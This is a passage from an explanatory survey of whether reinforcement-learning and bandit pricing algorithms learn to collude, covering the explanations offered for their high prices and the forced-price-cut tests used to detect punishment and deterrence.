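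The underlying cause is that an agent learns about its two actions at different speeds. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that an agent that updates all its estimates at the same speed learns to play a dominant action, if the game has one, whatever learning method its rivals use. This gives a theoretical basis for what Asker and colleagues found in simulations of synchronous updating. In one example, two firms with no costs charge either 0.5 or 2, and buyers go to the cheaper firm. Agents that update one estimate at a time can settle at either price. If they update both, then whenever both charge 0.5, each calculates that it would have sold nothing at 2. Its estimate for the high price drops to zero, so the agents can settle only at the competitive price of 0.5.

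Banchio and Mantegazza regard coupling as a form of collusion. On the narrow definition it is a failure to compete, because the agents have no memory. Their behavior can still resemble punishment while they are learning, because an agent whose rival cuts its price soon learns that the high price earns less and cuts its own price too. An experimenter can distinguish the two cases by freezing the agents' policies (switching off learning and exploration) and then forcing one agent to cut its price. A memoryless rival keeps its price the same, while a rival that has learned to punish still responds.

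### Experimenting at the same time

In *Less than meets the eye*, Lambin (2024) applies a related idea to the standard pricing experiment. While both agents are exploring, each learns what its prices earn against a rival that prices at random. These estimates persist after both agents stop exploring, when the rival no longer prices at random.

The two-price market shows how this can raise prices. Suppose both agents choose at random for a long time and then stop exploring in the same period. Against a random rival, the low price has earned 0.295 on average and the high price 0.228, so both agents begin with the low price. When both charge the low price, it earns only 0.223, so their estimate of it falls. After 17 periods the estimate drops below 0.228 and both agents switch to the high price, which then earns 0.338, so they never switch back. This history produces the kind of false estimate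 that the previous section's example started with.

The margin in this example is narrow, and the agents have to switch to the high price in the same period. An agent that switches alone earns 0.118, which lowers its estimate for the high price to 0.211, and it immediately returns to the low price.

Lambin's theory covers both agents that cycle and agents that settle on a constant price, which he counts in 64 per cent of the standard experiment's simulations. He also reports that a memoryless version of the experiment produces prices above the static Nash level, and concludes that punishment does not cause the high prices. But in Calvano and colleagues' own memoryless control runs, prices ended close to the competitive level. Differences in exploration could explain the conflict. In Banchio and Mantegazza's model, defection is the only resting point while exploration is above a threshold,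 so agents whose exploration fades slowly should already be competing when it falls below that threshold. Agents that stop exploring abruptly, or start with optimistic estimates, may not be competing by then.

High prices among memoryless agents would also not explain why agents with memory charge high prices, since Calvano and colleagues found that agents with memory came very close to a best reply to their rivals. Lambin argues that the apparent punishments are themselves a by-product of learning. One check is to hold the rival's final policy fixed and let the other agent explore again alone. That agent should find that price cuts raise its profit if its high price came from simultaneous experiments, and that they lower it if the rival's policy deters cuts.

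### Firms that reprice at different times

If coupling depends on agents switching together, it should weaken when they change prices at different times. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) tested this in the standard market. Each firm reprices at random moments, and with probability q the other firm reprices at the same moment. Each agent learns from its average profit between its own price changes.

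In the first experiment, memoryless agents had 20 prices and a constant exploration rate. Profits were well above the competitive level when exploration was low and q was high, and comparable to it when q was 0. In a separate run with two prices, the agents moved together for 100,000 updates, alternating between high and low prices, and then began to move separately. Their estimates fell, and after that both charged the low price most of the time. An agent that raises its price alone has to wait for its rival's next move, and in the meantime it learns from its profits that the high price is bad.

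The results differed for agents that could react to their rival's price. When they saw the rival's current price, profits stayed very high even when q was 0. When they saw just the rival's average price since their own last move, prices were high only when q was high, and at low q profits were barely above those of agents choosing at random.

Conjeaud and colleagues also looked for punishment patterns. They forced price cuts on trained agents and on agents that had updated their tables only once, then tested whether a clustering program could tell the two groups' reactions apart. It could consistently when agents saw the current price, but hardly at all when they saw the average price and rarely moved together. This shows that the trained agents share a recognisable reaction, but not that the reaction makes a price cut unprofitable.

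Staggering the price changes is therefore informative only if high prices survive it, in which case they are unlikely to come from memoryless coupling. If prices collapse, they could have depended on coupling, or on punishments that the agents can no longer target accurately because they see their rival's price only as an average. Conjeaud and colleagues argue that simultaneous repricing is unusual in retail markets, though it is required in some, such as Western Australia's petrol market, where stations have had to change their prices together once a day since 2001.

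### Bandit algorithms and demand noise

A bandit algorithm chooses repeatedly among a set of options and observes only the reward from the option it chose. One common version, UCB ("upper confidence bound"), scores each price by its average profit so far plus a bonus that is larger for prices it has tried less often, then charges the price with the highest score. It makes no random choices, so two copies that start alike and receive the same profits always charge the same price, like the optimistic agents of the previous section. They therefore never observe what one firm would earn by cutting its price alone.

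Random variation in demand breaks this symmetry, because the two copies no longer receive the same profits. In *Algorithmic Collusion: Supra-Competitive Prices via Independent Algorithms*, Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) studied sellers that ignore their competitors' prices and found that the outcome depends on how informative price trials are relative to the noise in demand. Long-run prices are consistent with the static Nash equilibrium when trials are not very informative, but they are higher, and can reach the monopoly level, when trials are informative.

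The effect seems to occur only when sellers are nearly identical. In *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026) tested several bandit algorithms under three models of demand. Of these, only UCB led to high prices, and only when all sellers used the same version of it. When sellers used different algorithms, prices quickly reached the Nash level, and the effect was much smaller with more than three sellers. They also cite Douglas and colleagues, who conclude that in a simple prisoner's dilemma, deterministic bandits always learn to cooperate, while bandits that explore at random never do.

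This appears to contradict Banchio and Mantegazza, whose agents explore at random and cooperate anyway. The difference may come from how the agents average their experience. A Q-learning agent moves its estimate for a price a fixed fraction of the way toward each new payoff. A bandit that keeps a plain average moves it 1/n of the way at the nth trial of that price, so it learns more from each trial of a price that it rarely charges. This roughly evens out the speed of learning across prices, in which case Banchio and Mantegazza's theory predicts competition.

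An agent's log of past prices can be used to distinguish correlated trials from punishment. If the trials are correlated, the log will contain few cases where the agent cut its price while its rival's stayed high, and those cuts will have been profitable. If the agent has learned to expect punishment, the log should contain many such cuts, followed by low prices from the rival.

### Demand estimates that leave out the rival

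Sellers may also estimate a demand curve and charge the price that maximises profit on it. Suppose a firm's sales are a − b × (own price) + c × (rival's price), but the firm fits a line that contains only its own price. In periods when its own price was high, its rival's price may have been high too, which kept sales up. The firm then concludes that its customers hardly mind paying more. The slope it estimates is

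b − c × r

where r is the amount by which the rival's price tended to rise when the firm's own price rose by 1. If r is positive, the firm underestimates how many sales a higher price will cost it.

When two identical firms without production costs make this mistake, the price at which both stop adjusting is

a / (2b − c − c × r)

When a is 2.5, b is 1 and c is 0.4, the firms settle at the static Nash price of 1.56 if r is 0, at 1.79 if r is 0.5, and at the monopoly price of 2.08 if r is 1. The bias lowers prices if the two prices have tended to move in opposite directions. With an r of −0.5, the firms settle at 1.39, below the static Nash price.

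Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2015) study this error in *Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition*. Their firms face no demand noise and do not experiment with prices, and a range of long-run prices is possible, depending on how the prices happened to move together. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, add noise and deliberate price experiments. If the experiments shrink over time, as they would for a monopolist learning efficiently, a range of long-run prices is still possible. Most simulated pairs of sellers settled above the Nash price when both experimented on the same schedule, but prices clustered around the Nash price when one seller experimented much more than the other.

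If the experiments never shrink, the sellers' independent price variations eventually dominate the data, r goes to zero, and prices converge to the Nash level. Wu and Zeevi prove this under a certain condition, but even in their simulations that violate it by a wide margin, prices show no sign of failing to converge. They conclude that high prices among sellers who ignore their rivals are better described as failures to learn than as emergent collusion.

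They also argue that such markets won't last, because a seller that includes its rival's price in its model earns more than one that leaves it out. This ranking assumes that sellers who ignore their rivals keep experimenting at full strength, which costs them profit in every period. Wu and Zeevi expect them to keep experimenting because a seller that experiments less than its rival usually ends up with the worse estimate. But two sellers that gradually reduce their experiments on the same schedule often earn more than they would under competition, and neither could tell from its own sales data that anything was wrong.

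An outsider can check whether a firm underestimates how strongly its sales respond to its price by varying that price at random, independently of the rival's, and measuring sales. If sales respond more strongly than the firm's model predicts, the error can explain a high price. A firm deterred from cutting its price by the threat of punishment could estimate the response correctly and still keep its price high.

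### Recurrent high-price episodes

*Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (Cho and Williams, 2024) studies firms that do watch their rival's price but misjudge how it responds to their own. Each firm cares only about current profit and fits a line by least squares to estimate how its rival's price varies with its own. Neither firm reacts to the other within the period, and each adds small independent random shocks to its price, so the correct slope is zero. A firm that believes this charges the Nash price, while a firm that believes the slope is 1 expects its rival to match any increase and charges the monopoly price.

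The two firms' shocks sometimes happen to move in the same direction for several periods. Both firms then estimate a positive slope and raise their prices. Because both prices have risen together, the new data seem to confirm the estimate, and the firms raise prices again. Within a few periods, prices are close to the monopoly price and stop rising. After that, only the independent shocks move prices, the estimated slope decays, and prices fall unevenly. One firm makes a large cut, the other stays high for a while and then undercuts it, and both drift back to the Nash price until the next episode.

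In the simulated market, the Nash price is 0.77 and the monopoly price is 1.67. Average profit was 0.680, compared with 0.591 under competition, which is a profit gain of about 0.37. The firms could also choose a simpler model that treats the rival's price as constant, but they gave it almost no weight because the mistaken model earned more.

Wu and Zeevi's sellers converge to the Nash price under constant experimentation, but Cho and Williams's firms keep leaving it. The results differ because the firms weight old data differently. Wu and Zeevi's sellers weight all observations equally, and Cho and Williams's firms would also converge if they did so. In the simulations, they instead give recent data more weight, as a firm might if it thought its market was changing. The less weight they give recent data, the less often they leave the Nash price.

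Prices in Cho and Williams's model look much like those of a cartel that breaks down into a price war and then re-forms. They conclude that parallel price increases are not evidence of collusion without inside information about the algorithm. The algorithm's stored estimates would provide that information. A firm in the model lowers its price because its own estimated slope has fallen, which can happen before any rival has undercut it. If one firm were forced to cut its price, the cut would be one more observation in its rival's data, and no rule in the rival's program prescribes a low price in response.

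### Noise that eliminates aggressive actions

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, describe an error that random noise causes rather than corrects. They simulate Q-learning traders who decide how much to trade on private information about an asset. A trader who trades aggressively takes profit from the other informed traders but is also more exposed to random orders from the rest of the market.

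An example with invented numbers shows the bias. A cautious order always earns 1.00. An aggressive order earns 1.70 or 0.50 with equal probability, and the agent's estimate starts at the correct average of 1.10. With a learning rate of 0.15, one bad result lowers the estimate to 1.01 and a second lowers it to 0.93. The agent then prefers the cautious order, and once it has stopped exploring, it never places the aggressive order again, so the estimate stays too low. The effect of a lucky run does not last, because the agent keeps placing the aggressive order and later results bring the estimate back down. Dou and colleagues call this bias over-pruning. When all the traders discard their aggressive orders this way, they all earn more than they would under competition.

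The agent observes its own profits but cannot tell bad luck from a bad action. Changing the amount of noise helps to identify the cause of high prices. Noise makes punishment harder to sustain because traders rely on the market price to detect deviations, and noise obscures them. Dou and colleagues find punishing strategies only when noise is limited, whereas profits from over-pruning persist when noise is high. Hansen and colleagues' bandits, whose high prices come from correlated trials, stop charging those prices as noise increases. Prices that fall as noise rises are therefore consistent with both punishment and correlated trials, but prices that stay high in a very noisy market point towards over-pruning.

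## Forcing one agent to cut its price and watching the rival

None of the causes in the last two sections requires a rival that answers price cuts. A researcher with access to the trained agents can look for such an answer directly, by making one agent cut its price and recording what the other does. Economists call this an impulse-response test. Calvano and colleagues made it central to their 2020 case that Q-learning agents collude. It has six steps:

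1. Train two agents together until their behaviour settles.
2. Freeze both policies and let the agents reach their usual prices.
3. For one period, override one agent's choice. Set the price that would earn it the most in that period if the rival kept its usual price.
4. Release the agent, so that both follow their frozen policies again.
5. Record both prices until they settle.
6. Compare the deviating agent's discounted profit with what it would have earned without the cut.

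The gain from deviating is

G = Σ (over t = 0, 1, 2, …) δᵗ × (profit after the forced cut − usual profit)

where t = 0 is the period of the cut. Take the unresponsive pair from the first section, in which each agent charges 1.78 whatever happens. A forced cut to 1.62 earns the deviating agent an extra 0.031 in the first period and changes nothing afterwards, so G is positive and the agent had been missing a profitable cut. If the rival answers with low prices, later losses may outweigh the 0.031. G is then negative, and the agent was right not to make that cut.

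### The 2020 results

Calvano and colleagues applied the test to the 1,000 sessions they had run at their main settings, where the average profit gain was 0.85. The forced cut lost money in more than 95 per cent of cases. The rival lowered its price in the next period, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. Prices stayed well above the static Nash level even at the start of the price war, so the punishment was milder than it could have been.

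The deviating agent lost 3 to 4 per cent of its discounted profit on average. At a discount factor of 0.95, a constant stream of profit is worth 20 periods' profit, so the loss equals 60 to 80 per cent of one period's profit. The cut from 1.78 to 1.62 brings in about 10 per cent of one period's profit, so the price war costs the agent several times what the cut earns it.

Calvano and colleagues also tried every other possible price cut, and cuts that lasted five periods. The pattern of prices was similar.

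### A settled price of 1.78

When both agents had settled at 1.78 and one was forced to cut its price, the rival lowered its own by about 13 per cent, to roughly 1.54, whatever the size of the cut. The table shows the deviating agent's profit over time after a cut to 1.62, if both agents charge 1.54 in the next period and then return to 1.78 one step of the price grid at a time.

| Period | Prices | Deviating agent's profit | Change from usual 0.322 | Discounted change |
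|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.62 against 1.78 | 0.354 | +0.031 | +0.031 |
| 2 | both 1.54 | 0.252 | −0.071 | −0.067 |
| 3 | both 1.58 | 0.266 | −0.056 | −0.051 |
| 4 | both 1.62 | 0.280 | −0.042 | −0.036 |
| 5 | both 1.66 | 0.293 | −0.030 | −0.024 |
| 6 | both 1.70 | 0.304 | −0.018 | −0.014 |
| 7 | both 1.74 | 0.314 | −0.008 | −0.006 |

The changes add up to about −0.17, a loss of 2.6 per cent of the value of staying at 1.78 for ever. The first period of low prices alone costs twice what the cut earned. The measured losses were 3 to 4 per cent, so the real price wars were on average somewhat more costly than this one.

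In period 2, the deviating agent chose its price at the same time as its rival, before it had seen any retaliation. After a small cut it lowered its price further, and after a deep cut it raised it, ending up on average just above its rival. Calvano and colleagues infer that it anticipated the punishment, because it would otherwise have had no reason to go lower while its rival's last price was still high.

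The rival's response is harder to interpret, because even a firm that maximizes only its current profit would lower its price after a cut. Suppose such a firm expects the deviating agent to repeat its last price. Under the demand formula, its best response to a price of 1.62 is about 1.54, almost the same as the learned response in the standard test. For other cuts, the learned response differs from this best-response baseline. The baseline is about 1.59 after the smallest cut, to 1.74, and about 1.45 after the deepest, to 1.43, while the trained agents responded with about 1.54 in every case. They were therefore harsher than the baseline after small cuts and gentler after deep ones. A rival that always chose its best current response would also have no reason to lead prices back up to 1.78.

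Calvano and colleagues found that harsher responses went with higher profits. They varied the learning and exploration settings and measured the rival's percentage price cut in the period after the deviation. Its correlation with the profit gain was 76.2 per cent, which they take as a further sign of genuine collusion. Part of this correlation may be arithmetic. If agents drop to about 1.54 whatever price they had settled at, those that had settled at 1.85 fall by 17 per cent and those at 1.70 by only 9 per cent. The percentage cut would then rise with the settled price even if it did nothing to keep that price high.

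### Best replies on and off the usual path

The forced cut tries one alternative at a time. Calvano and colleagues also calculated the best possible policy against each rival's frozen policy, the check that the section on exploration described. If both agents are already playing a best reply at the prices they actually charge, the pair is in a Nash equilibrium on the path of play. About half of the sessions passed, but the rate depended heavily on how the session had ended:

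| How the session ended | Share of sessions | Average profit gain | Sessions in Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant prices | 64% | 0.86 | 67% |
| Cycle of two periods | 24% | 0.85 | 29% |
| Longer cycle | 12% | 0.79 | 2.5% |
| All sessions | 100% | 0.85 | 50.5% |

Sessions in equilibrium had an average profit gain of 0.854, compared with 0.849 for all sessions, so the high prices do not depend on the agents' mistakes. But a high profit gain does not show that agents are in equilibrium. Agents in long price cycles almost never played best replies to each other and still had a profit gain of 0.79. In other sessions, many of the failures to play a best reply were trivial, such as choosing the grid price just above the ideal one instead of the one just below.

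A stricter standard is subgame perfection, which requires both agents to play best replies in all 225 states, including those that only a deviation would reach. Very few pairs met it. The loss averaged 1.8 per cent over all states, compared with 0.2 per cent on the usual path. The economic definition of collusion requires a credible threat. The agents' threats were effective, but by this standard they were usually not quite credible. A frozen agent carries out its threat because it does whatever its table prescribes. An agent that was still learning, and had to punish often, might learn a better response.

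### Where every state leads

Frozen policies are deterministic, so each pair of last period's prices leads to exactly one pair of new prices. Calvano and colleagues drew this as a graph, with a point for each of the 225 price pairs and an arrow from each pair to the one that follows it. Following the arrows from any pair shows where the market would end up if something pushed prices to that pair.

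In 92 per cent of sessions, every state led back to the usual prices, and in 98 per cent, at most two states did not. In the plotted session, the return took six steps on average and never more than 18. Prices first moved towards low and similar levels and then climbed together, even when both agents had been moved away from their usual prices. Under a trigger strategy, most states would instead lead to permanently low prices.

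The graph shows that the agents can restart cooperation after almost any disturbance. It is weaker evidence that they punish price cuts, since agents that return to cooperation from any starting point will also return after a price cut, with or without punishment.

### Replication and harder markets

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test on 1,024 pairs of agents they had trained themselves. The rival lowered its price in 1,013 of them. Prices returned to their earlier level or cycle in 98.2 per cent of pairs, after 4.7 periods on average, and the one-period cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent. The pattern is therefore not an artifact of the original program, although they reject the usual interpretation of it.

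The test can also give the opposite result. In one variation by Calvano and colleagues, a firm entered and left the market at random. The average profit gain was a little under 0.60, still far above the competitive level, but punishments were mild and a sizeable fraction of the forced cuts were profitable. Fewer than 10 per cent of these sessions were in equilibrium. In many of them the agents were missing a profitable cut, although the profit gain alone would suggest a weaker version of the same collusion. Price wars, by contrast, tended to be longer and harsher with three permanent firms than with two.

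### Firms that take turns

Timo Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, studied Q-learning agents that take turns setting prices. Calvano and colleagues explain that each firm keeps its price for two periods and bases it only on the rival's current price. According to Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, Klein found that these agents can learn high prices supported by punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso add that the outcome was sensitive to how finely Klein divided the range of prices.

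When agents take turns setting prices, the rival replies while the low price is still in force, so even a rival with no interest in punishing anyone has reason to lower its own price. That drop is therefore weaker evidence of collusion than it would be with simultaneous pricing, and more depends on whether the reply is harsher than the rival's own profit would justify. Calvano and colleagues doubt that turn-taking is realistic, because software can change prices very quickly, and they note that being committed to a price may itself make coordination easier.

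### Deep reinforcement learning

Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, so one experience changes the agent's estimates for many situations. Such agents can learn faster and handle more information than a Q-learner with a table. Forcing them to deviate has given mixed results.

Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, trained 100 pairs of soft actor-critic agents, which are rewarded for keeping some randomness in their choices as well as for profit. The agents played in the standard market but could choose any price in the range. At several points in training, Frick froze the networks, removed the randomness, let the agents settle for 50 periods and then forced each agent in turn to make its best one-period cut. After 50,000 periods of training, about a twentieth of what Q-learners need, 36 per cent of the cuts were unprofitable. In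 those cases the rival punished the cut for one period, and the two agents then raised their prices by matching each other until they returned to their original prices.

The share of cuts that were unprofitable was 41 per cent after 10,000 periods, 29 per cent after 30,000 and 36 per cent after 50,000. It was highest at 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the static Nash level. An agent at the Nash price gains nothing from a cut even if no rival reacts, so an unprofitable cut is a sign of deterrence only when the settled price is high.

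Frick reports that the profitable cuts typically gained only hundredths of a per cent. This does not mean that the agents were nearly deterred, because Frick averages the percentage change in profit over 100 periods, so a gain in one period shrinks a hundredfold. The agents' profit gain was also only about 0.30, which corresponds to both charging about 1.56. By the demand formula, the best cut from there raises profit by 0.9 per cent for one period if the rival ignores it, or 0.009 per cent averaged over 100 periods. The median gain Frick measured was 0.003 per cent, and a quarter of the gains exceeded 0.017 per cent. One would expect gains of this size if many of the rivals hardly responded.

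Frick also tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a method that adjusts the agent's policy directly in small steps. The PPO agents reached profit gains above 0.80 in about 5,000 periods, much closer to the monopoly outcome than the soft actor-critic agents came. But they got there by failing to compete, since they charged high prices whatever their rival did.

Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found nearly competitive prices using the same method. In the standard market, pairs of PPO agents had a profit gain of about 0, pairs of deep Q-networks (DQN, the neural version of Q-learning) about 0.1, and pairs of ordinary Q-learners about 0.6. The type of algorithm evidently does not determine the price on its own, since PPO produced nearly monopoly profits in one implementation and competitive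 ones in the other.

One experiment by Deng and colleagues comes close to forcing a deviation. They froze a trained Q-learner and let a new PPO or DQN agent learn against it. The Q-learner kept charging about 1.75 to 1.80, while the new agent settled at about 1.60 and mostly earned more than its share of the monopoly profit. Lasting undercutting was profitable, so the frozen policy did not deter it. Calvano and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that their own Q-learners left very little room for exploitation. The Q-learners in the two studies may therefore have reached high prices for different reasons.

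Banerjee (2026), in *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, gave DQN agents a summary of recent prices, including whether the rival had just cut or raised its price. The agents settled at 1.646, a price index of 0.38. When Banerjee held one agent's price about 0.16 below its usual level for five periods, the other lowered its price by 0.057. When the cut was about 0.24, the other lowered its price by 0.074. Banerjee calls this punishment, but both responses are smaller than the best response of an agent that only maximised current profit. By the demand formula, that agent would lower its price from 1.646 to about 1.48 after the first cut and about 1.45 after the second, falls of about 0.17 and 0.20. A separate test supports the claim of punishment better. Banerjee forced one agent to make a deep cut from a high price and found that its later losses outweighed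 any immediate gain. The high starting price matters because an equally deep cut from 1.646 would lose money at once, even against a rival that did not react.

*By Fair Means or Foul* (Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with inferring collusion without a test of this kind. The researchers trained groups of three or five DQN or PPO agents and inferred collusion from high prices and a regular up-and-down pattern. But prices were just as high when each agent could see only its own last price and its cost. A frozen policy with only those inputs cannot respond to a rival's cut, so a threat of retaliation cannot be holding these prices up. The researchers suggest that the agents learn about their rivals through their own profits. Profits could affect what the agents learn during training, but they are not an input to the finished policy, so it cannot use them to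 detect a deviation.

The clearest deterrence among neural-network agents comes from a trading game rather than a pricing one. Koulouris and Campajola trained ten pairs of PPO agents, with each agent having to sell 100 units of an asset over ten periods. Sales push the price down, so both agents do best if both sell slowly, but each can gain by selling early. The agents could see how the price had moved since the start. When Koulouris and Campajola forced one agent to sell too much in the first period, the other sold faster in periods two to five. This response cost the deviating agent more than it had gained, in all ten pairs and whichever agent deviated. The punishing agent could have earned more by selling its remaining units in a less punitive way, so its response was harsher than ordinary profit-seeking would produce, which a drop in price alone would not show.

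### What the test requires

The experimenter needs access to the agents because step 6 compares two histories that start from the same point, one with the price cut and one without. In a real market, only one of them happens. A firm can cut its own price and watch its competitor, but demand may change in the meantime, and the competitor may be reacting to something else.

The experimenter also has to freeze the agents' policies, because a rival that is still learning may lower its price without having learned to punish, as the memoryless agents in the previous section do. If an agent never stops learning in use, the result applies only to its policy at the moment it was frozen.

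Finally, researchers have to choose the deviation. It should be profitable if the rival ignores it, since otherwise a loss is no evidence of how the rival responded. In the standard market, they can calculate the best one-period cut from the demand formula. Koulouris and Campajola could not do this, so they trained a new agent against a fixed copy of the usual selling pattern and used the first trade it learned to make. The length of the deviation also matters. Of the one-period cuts that were unprofitable for Frick's agents, 17 per cent were no longer unprofitable when Frick repeated them for five periods. An agent deterred from one kind of cut may still be missing another profitable one, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found such cuts in nearly all of their pairs.

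## Why a price war after a deviation may not be a punishment

Critics of the impulse-response test accept that a price war follows a forced cut. They argue that agents may respond this way to any disturbance, or that the response deters one kind of cut but not a more profitable one. Defenders have answered some of these objections, and some of the critics' tests are weaker evidence than they seem.

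### Price rises also start price wars

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, observed aggressive price wars after price rises as well as price cuts, although a cartel has no obvious reason to punish a member for charging too much. They also report that agents may settle at outcomes worse than the static Nash equilibrium and penalise departures from those outcomes.

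Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same response to price rises in their 1,024 trained pairs. They forced one agent to charge the monopoly price for one period. In 960 pairs the rival lowered its price, from a usual 1.78 to about 1.51 on average, and prices then returned to their old level. Under the demand formula, such a rise lowers the agent's own profit by about 0.06 and raises its rival's by 0.07, so the rival is starting a price war in response to a move that benefited it.

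Ordinary profit-seeking explains part of this drop. A rival that expected the monopoly price to last would maximize its profit by undercutting it at about 1.66, already below 1.78. But 1.51 is far lower, so the response to a price rise exceeds the best-response baseline, as does the response to a small price cut.

Calvano and colleagues replied in 2023 that punishing higher prices is compatible with genuine collusion, since trigger strategies do it too. Not all trigger strategies do, however. Harrington's version, described in the first section, punishes only prices below the agreed one, while a stricter version punishes any departure from it. Both deter price cuts equally well. A firm that raises its price alone loses money anyway, so threatening to punish price rises doesn't change what firms do. Epivent and Lambin accept that punishing higher prices can occur in equilibrium.

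The reply does not explain how the agents came to behave this way. A person could work out that a trigger strategy punishes any deviation, upward or downward, but a Q-learner learns only from its own trials. Calvano and colleagues themselves call it puzzling that an agent would learn by trial and error to punish price increases. The agent may never have learned a response to price increases, and may set a low price in any situation it has rarely encountered.

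### Returning to the usual price

If agents respond the same way to price cuts and price rises, the price war might just be a disturbed system returning to rest. In 2020 Calvano and colleagues argued against this because prices overshoot. After the smallest possible cut, from 1.78 to 1.74, the rival lowered its price to about 1.54. A system that was only returning to rest would have moved from 1.74 towards 1.78.

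Overshooting rules out a smooth return but not an irregular one, because a frozen policy is a table that can assign very different prices to neighbouring states. If the rival's next price were drawn at random from the grid, it would fall below 1.78 in 60 per cent of cases and average 1.70. In the pairs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained, it fell in 99 per cent of cases, by 0.30 on average. Training therefore pushed the response downwards, though this comparison alone doesn't show why.

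The return to the old price is much weaker evidence. Two frozen agents can only move among 225 states, so they must eventually repeat themselves, either at constant prices or in a cycle. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso traced the path from every state, as the 2020 study had done, and in 914 of the 1,024 pairs (89 per cent) all 225 states led to the same resting point.

They also gave 1,024 pairs of agents random tables instead of trained ones and disturbed them in the same way:

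| | Trained pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of resting points | 1.13 | 3.39 |
| Average share of states leading to the main one | 99.3% | 77.5% |
| Disturbances followed by an exact return | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Average number of periods to return | 5.1 | 14.1 |

Untrained agents return to their earlier prices after a deviation 70 per cent of the time. Training makes the return faster and nearly certain, and the price they settle at is usually high. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the pairs of agents are calibrated to return to their earlier prices, which they distinguish from deterring a price cut.

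The claim that prices in a pair with one resting point must follow the same course after a cut as after a rise is too strong. Prices must end at the same point, but they can take different paths to it. Deterrence depends on the profits along the way, and several periods of low prices can make a cut unprofitable wherever prices end up.

*Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) gives an example. It studies Q-learners in the two-price market from the section on exploration, but gives them a memory of one period. One of the equilibria it finds is "win-stay lose-shift", in which each agent charges the high price if both firms charged the same price last period, and the low price if they charged different ones.

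If one of two such agents cuts its price, it earns 0.368 instead of 0.338. The two prices now differ, so in the next period both agents charge the low price and earn 0.223. Because their prices then match, both return to the high price. The cut gains 0.030 and costs 0.115 a period later, so it loses money at any discount factor above about 0.27. Yet all four states of this market lead back to the high price within two periods. A stick-and-carrot scheme in the larger market can have the same property. We would therefore expect a single resting point from agents that punish briefly and then forgive, so finding one is evidence only against permanent punishment.

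Agents do learn this strategy. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) reports that the most successful Q-learners in its own simplified market adopted win-stay lose-shift.

### The same price war without an equilibrium

Den Boer and colleagues use the two-price market to attack the inference from a price war to collusion. They construct a pair of strategies that produces the standard pattern when one firm has to cut its price, although the pair is not in equilibrium:

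| Last period's prices | Firm 1's next price | Firm 2's next price |
|---|---|---|
| Both high | High | High |
| Firm 1 low, firm 2 high | Low | Low |
| Firm 1 high, firm 2 low | High | High |
| Both low | High | High |

If firm 1 is forced to cut its price, both firms charge the low price in the next period and return to the high price in the one after that. Firm 1 loses money, exactly as it would against win-stay lose-shift. But firm 1 never reacts to a cut by firm 2, so firm 2 could charge the low price for ever and earn 0.368 per period instead of 0.338, a gain of 9 per cent.

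The example shows that forcing one firm to cut its price cannot establish that the pair is in equilibrium. Firm 2 does punish firm 1, so this is not a price war without punishment. Forcing firm 2 to cut as well would expose the problem, because its cut would be profitable. Such one-sided pairs cannot explain much of the 2020 evidence. If the experimenter picks the deviating agent without knowing its role, half the cuts in these pairs should be profitable. Fewer than 5 per cent of all the cuts in that evidence were profitable, so at most about a tenth of the sessions could have been one-sided.

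Den Boer and colleagues also objected that the best-known graph of the price war shows mean prices over all sessions, which could hide many sessions in which the rival did not respond. The later replication removes this doubt, since the rival lowered its price in nearly every pair.

In the simulations of the two-price market, 41 per cent of 1,000 pairs ended with both agents playing win-stay lose-shift and 2.4 per cent with both playing a permanent trigger strategy. Both strategies punish deviations. Another 3.6 per cent of pairs always charged the low price, and the remaining 53 per cent were not in equilibrium. Since both firms charged the high price about 75 per cent of the time, punishing equilibria cannot account for all of the high prices.

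The 53 per cent figure overstates the failure to learn, because Den Boer and colleagues require each agent to play a best reply in every state, a strict standard that very few pairs met in the 2020 experiment. A pair can deter price cuts and still fail this standard because one agent responds badly in a state the pair hardly ever reaches.

The timing of the learning and the effect of exploration also suggest that agents learn punishing strategies in response to incentives rather than by accident. Reacting to a rival's last price is pointless while the rival still makes many random choices. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that win-stay lose-shift becomes an equilibrium only once the chance of a random choice falls below 29 per cent, and pairs using it began to appear in numbers at just that point in the simulations. The share of pairs in a punishing equilibrium was 55 per cent when exploration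 faded most slowly and 1 per cent when it faded fastest.

### Defining collusion by the algorithm

Den Boer and colleagues also propose a different definition of collusion. The usual definition depends on whether two strategies, meaning rules for reacting to past prices, are best replies to each other. They object that firms choose algorithms rather than strategies, and that a competitor need not choose the same algorithm. Under their definition, an algorithm is collusive only if it reaches high prices and profits against a copy of itself or a similar algorithm, and also performs well against reasonable competitive algorithms.

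An algorithm that always charged the monopoly price would fail this test, because any competitor could undercut it. Den Boer and colleagues think a successful algorithm would probably need a routine for colluding, a routine for competing, and a way of deciding which suits the current rival. To bring the simulations closer to real markets, they add that demand should be random and unknown to the firms, that the firms should not have to start at the same moment, and that profit should count from the first period.

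Counting a firm's profits from the first period makes a large difference because, with a discount factor of 0.95, everything after period 165 adds less than 0.1 per cent to their discounted value. The agents take hundreds of thousands of periods to settle, and during the first 165 they choose prices almost entirely at random. Random choice on the standard grid yields a profit gain of about 0.50 because most available prices are above the static Nash price. On a grid centred on the Nash price, random choice earns less than competition would.

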